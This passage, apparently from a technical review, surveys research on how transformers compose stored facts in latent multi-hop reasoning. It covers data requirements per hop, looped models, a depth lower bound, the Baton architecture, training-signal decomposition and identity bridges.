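| Practised, practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated, practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised, isolated | near 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated, isolated | near 0% | 84% | 66% |

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, because an appendix to the same paper gives a looped model about 80% in the second row and about 60% in the fourth. The real facts are also unusually dense, since they come from the neighbourhoods of 100 very well-connected people.

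The upper layers can use a stored fact only if the bridge reaches them in a suitable form. The cosine similarity between the bridge's state at layer 5 and the same entity's state at layer 1 when it appears in the prompt was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model. When Zhang and colleagues kept the weights separate and trained the upper layers on all the single facts in input form, accuracy reached nearly 100% for a practised fact followed by an isolated one. But it fell to about 6% for the reverse order, apparently because the extra training disturbed the states that isolated facts produce.

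### More hops need more data

Longer chains add another difficulty. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025, not the team behind CaKE) trained the 12-layer GPT-2 Small architecture from scratch on questions with two, three or four hops. Their larger artificial world has 500 people and 20 relations, with questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" They also trained the model on a profile of each person that states all of that person's single facts.

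The test questions were new but used the same kinds of combination as the training questions. The table shows the smallest training set the team tried that gave over 80% accuracy, their threshold for success. The last two columns follow from the size of the world.

| Hops | Training questions needed | Possible questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
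| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each additional hop requires far more training data. Training on a million four-hop questions gave only 6.3% accuracy. The model does generalise, since it needs to see a smaller share of the possible questions as chains get longer, but the number of possible questions grows faster than that share shrinks. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations of every four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough. These chains still had four facts, so the main problem seems to be the number of relation combinations rather than the length of the chain.

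Teaching short chains before long ones reduced the number of training questions needed for four hops from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing short and long chains from the start helped much less. The number of questions needed still grew with chain length when training started from the pretrained GPT-2, and in models of up to 770 million parameters tested on a smaller world.

### One layer after another

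In the model that had learned four hops, Yao and colleagues found that trained classifiers could identify all three bridges and the answer from the last token's state, but did badly at other positions. They also replaced the last token's state with the state from a question that differed in one of these four entities. Changing the first entity mattered most at layer 1, changing the second mattered at layers 2 and 3, and changing the later ones mattered in higher layers. Liu and colleagues doubt that pretrained models follow this hop-by-hop order.

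The bridge forms at a different position than in pretrained models, though. With the relations in the same order, Biran and colleagues could often decode the bridge at the subject before information reached the last token. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it forms at the first relation, which comes after the entity. The position where a small model does its lookups is therefore a poor guide to where other models do theirs, even if the order of the hops is the same.

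On the smaller world, accuracy with three layers was 96% on two-hop questions, but only 55% on three-hop questions and 38% on four-hop questions. With five layers, it was at least 95% on all three. Each additional hop seems to require roughly one more layer, although these runs were preliminary.

### The depth bound

Yao and colleagues also prove that depth has to grow with the number of hops in the worst case. For k hops, a model with L layers, H attention heads, width d and p bits of precision needs

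L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof counts the bits that attention can carry to the last four positions. All the relations come before the entity in the question, so the causal mask prevents their positions from receiving information about the entity. The last four positions have to receive everything about the relations through attention. Each head can deliver one vector of at most pd bits per position and layer, so H heads per layer can deliver at most 4LpdH bits over L layers.

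Those bits must distinguish all the different functions that a chain of k relations can produce. Yao and colleagues construct a world where two relations produce at least (3/2)ᵏ such functions. One relation moves every entity but one around a circle, and the other sends one particular entity to a dead end. Telling the functions apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH ≥ k/2, which gives the bound.

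The result requires three conditions. It holds only for some sets of relations, because others allow shortcuts. The number of hops can be at most the number of entities minus two. The attention weights must not depend on the entity in the question. Yao and colleagues consider this last assumption reasonable because they see no way such a dependence would help, but nobody has proved the bound without it.

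The bound is also very loose. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so one layer would satisfy the inequality for a chain of a million hops. The theorem shows that a model of fixed width can't handle ever longer chains without more layers. It doesn't explain why the trained models needed about one layer per hop, because it measures how much information gets through, not how many lookups must happen in sequence.

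### Looping for longer chains

Kohli and colleagues tested looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, on a world the same size as Zhang and colleagues', with the same number of two-hop training questions. The test questions combined two isolated facts. With one pass through its four layers, the model failed completely, and so did an ordinary eight-layer model, which uses as much computation as two passes. In the ordinary model, the bridge was readable but the second hop failed, as Zhang and colleagues also found. With two or more passes, the looped model learned to answer the questions.

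The model learned in three stages. It memorised the training questions after roughly 100 passes through the data, then learned new combinations of practised facts, and could combine isolated facts only after about 10,000 passes.

Looping also lets models follow longer chains. In a smaller world, where the team added a hop each time the model reached 95% accuracy, a model with six loops learned chains of 13 hops and one with eight loops learned chains of 16. With more loops at test time than in training, these models reached 17 and 24 hops, respectively. The first few hops were by far the hardest to learn. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn four hops, but very few more to learn up to 19.

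As the model runs more loops, the gap between the score of the right entity and that of the highest-scoring wrong entity rises to a peak and then shrinks. Kohli and colleagues call this decline overthinking. The peak is lower for longer chains. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

### Whether looping is enough

Zhang and Chen report the opposite result. They trained a looped model with four layers and two passes on two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The training data included the single facts of both worlds, but two-hop sentences from only one. Neither this model nor an ordinary eight-layer model ever answered more than 1.2% of two-hop questions about the other world correctly.

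Zhang and Chen attribute the difference mainly to the amount of practice. Their looped model was trained on two or four two-hop sentences per fact in the practised world, compared with about seven in the work of Kohli and colleagues and 12.6 in a successful experiment by Wang and colleagues with shared weights. Zhang and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues, put the minimum for grokking at about 5.4. By that standard, Zhang and Chen's plain looped model had too little practice to learn even the ordinary task, so its failure in the other world is unsurprising. On new questions about the practised world, it ended at only 16 to 25%.

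Zhang and Chen's test was also harder because no entity in their second world had ever been a bridge. In the two successful studies, the isolated facts were a random 5%, so nearly every entity also had practised facts and served as a bridge in some training questions. Looping may let a model use a new fact about a familiar bridge but not an entirely new bridge. Running the two-world test with seven or more two-hop sentences per fact would separate the two explanations.

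Zhang and Chen found a looped design that works with little practice. Between the two passes, their Baton models put the input vector of the bridge entity predicted by the first pass into an extra slot. The second pass can then treat the bridge as if it had appeared in the prompt. The best version scored 99% on questions about the world it had not practised on.

Success depended on the form of the bridge. When Zhang and Chen put the raw hidden state into the slot instead, the model still identified at least 99.9% of the bridges but answered at most 3% of the questions correctly. It got over 90% right in the practised world, so it had learned the second hop only for familiar bridges. This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed even when the second facts were stored in higher layers, if those layers had learned to respond to the bridge's name and not to the state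 the first hop produces.

### Training on every word

The 99% result comes from training only on the final answer, as Wang and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues also did. Language models ordinarily learn to predict every word, which can interfere with finding the bridge. In a sentence of the form "a's mother's birthplace is c", the natural place to work out who the mother is comes just before "birthplace", but ordinary training teaches the model to predict "birthplace" there. One version of Baton finds the bridge at that position. With ordinary training, its accuracy in the unpractised world was at most 1%. When Zhang and Chen removed only the training target at that position, accuracy peaked at 93% on average.

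Their best version avoids the conflict by finding the bridge in a separate stream that has no words to predict. It learned to answer questions about the unpractised world under ordinary training too, but then lost part of the ability. To find out why, Zhang and Chen split the training signal at each word into three parts:

q − y = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − y)

Here q is the model's prediction and y is the word that actually follows. p_train is how often each word follows in the training sentences, and p_ref is the prediction based on the relevant facts, with all entities treated alike. The second part pulls the model towards accidents of the sample, such as which of a person's relations happen to appear. The third is noise from seeing one sentence at a time. The researchers could remove these parts by changing the targets.

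| Training signal | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 99% | 99% |
| Every word | 78% | 49% |
| Every word, without the noise | 93% | 73% |
| Every word, without the noise or the accidents | 93% | 58% |

The decline therefore doesn't come only from memorising accidents of the sample. During the decline, the model could still recall all the single facts and usually found the bridge, so the second hop got worse. With the cleanest targets, the decline disappeared when Zhang and Chen stopped training on the words before the answer in two-hop sentences. They don't know how training on those words damages the second hop.

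Ordinary training doesn't prevent latent reasoning altogether. Yao and colleagues trained a model on every token, and it still reached 100% accuracy on new four-hop questions, though they didn't separately test facts that the model had never combined.

### When a stored fact becomes readable

A second hop can start only once the first has finished. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, measured how soon a looped model retrieves a single fact. They trained models on artificial biographies and fitted a lens to each loop. For an attribute with K equally likely values, they define the readable information after loop t as

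M(t) = log₂K − CE(t)

CE is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits still needed to identify the right value from the lens's output. A lens scores zero if it does no better than guessing and log₂K if it is perfect, which is 7.64 bits for a choice among 200 cities.

Models trained on facts about more people retrieved those facts later. With four loops, 95% of the final information was readable after 1.99 loops for 20,000 people and after 3.77 for 100,000, though the final amount was nearly the same. Ordinary models of similar size retrieved facts even later. At 100,000 people, they reached half of their final information at 92% of their depth, which would leave almost no layers for a second hop.

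This delay isn't necessary, however. When the team trained the models to answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. Training that scores only the final answer doesn't reward a model for reaching it sooner. The layer at which a fact becomes decodable can therefore reflect what the training rewarded rather than how much computation the lookup needs.

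Massoli and colleagues also tested whether later hops depend on the bridges. They used ten-hop chains in a model released by Kohli and colleagues, where the bridges become decodable in the order of the chain. At one position, they replaced only the part of the state that identifies the current entity with the same part from another chain. Over loops 2 to 5, the final answer changed to match the new entity in at least 79% of cases, 67 to 82 percentage points more often than after a random change of the same size. When the replacement came from a different route to the same entity, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases.

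These results are among the strongest evidence for hop-by-hop reasoning in any model. They show that the model uses the bridge entities, rather than just encoding them in a readable form. The second test also shows that the later hops depend on the entity, not on how the model reached it. Each pass through the four layers usually carried the change to the next two entities.

### Identity bridges

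Another way to align the two forms of a bridge is to change the training text. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, study *identity bridges*, training examples that link an entity to itself, such as "Hay is Hay". These examples could help a model that has learned "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" to combine the two facts.

The explanation is that training gives similar internal representations to inputs that lead to the same output. "Russ's spouse" leads to Hay, and the identity bridge makes "Hay" lead to Hay too. As the two representations become more alike, what the model learns about one input, including the birthplace, carries over to the other. This would close the gap that Balesni and colleagues suspected between "Hay" as an output and "Hay" as an input.

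Xu and colleagues prove that this kind of transfer happens in a heavily simplified one-block transformer with a linear feature layer. They also find that when training has two phases, the model has to learn that two entities are alike before it learns the new property of one of them. In the reverse order, it can fit all the training facts and still fail to transfer the property. Experiments on pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters broadly agree with the theory.

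Resemblance alone is a crude basis for two-hop reasoning. In one of their examples, a model learns that two animals have feathers and that one is a bird, and concludes that the other is too. If Russ himself came to resemble Hay in the same way, the model might give Hay's birthplace as Russ's. A good test would ask for both birthplaces and pass only models that distinguish them.

### Artificial facts in two languages

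The same controls could show when a model stores one copy of a fact for all its languages and when it stores several. Harrasse and colleagues trained small models from scratch and varied the share of each language, but not which facts appeared in each language. An artificial world could give every entity a name in each of two languages, with some facts stated in both languages and others in only one. Asking for a fact in the language where it never appeared would measure transfer, because the model could not have read the answer in that language.

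In models trained on artificial facts, Zhang and colleagues found that entities with similar connections to other entities tend to have similar states at layer 5. "Germany" and "Allemagne" might therefore develop similar states if the English and French training texts state enough of the same facts about the country. If Xu and colleagues' result on learning order also applies, a model that learns these shared facts before an English-only fact should transfer that fact to French, while a model that learns them afterward might not. Neither study tested these predictions. Even if the model merged the two names into one entity, it might not answer correctly in French, because it would still have to convert what it retrieved.

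### What carries over to pretrained models

The importance of the second fact is the finding with the best support outside artificial worlds. Balesni and colleagues' models failed to combine two isolated, invented facts but had some success when the second fact was real. These cases correspond to Zhang and colleagues' splits if the pretraining text had used the real fact as a second hop. If the same pattern holds, models should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented, which would be easy to test.

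The difference between countries and years in SOCRATES could have the same cause. If Yang and colleagues' explanation is right, models have had more practice using facts about countries as second hops than facts about years.

These thresholds probably don't carry over to large pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues report that a graph built from a public set of multi-hop questions contains about 0.5 two-hop combinations per fact, far below the 5.4 that grokking seemed to require. Yet large pretrained models combine some facts that nobody is likely to have written down together. Ordinary text may contain more two-hop combinations than such a graph suggests, or the models may need fewer because they have already learned to combine other facts. The deeper recall paths that Hochman and colleagues found could indicate that the models also store extra copies of facts in higher layers.

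The strict order of the hops is also likely to be clearer in models trained on artificial facts, because random facts give a model little basis for guessing. Training on ordinary text rewards a model for guessing early from the wording of the question.

The decline that Zhang and Chen observed may matter less in practice. They trained their models on the same small set of sentences 3,000 times, while large language models are trained on most of their text only a few times. The underlying conflict could still be present in any model that learns by predicting the next word, because the position where working out the bridge entity would be most useful is often one where the model is trained to predict a different word.
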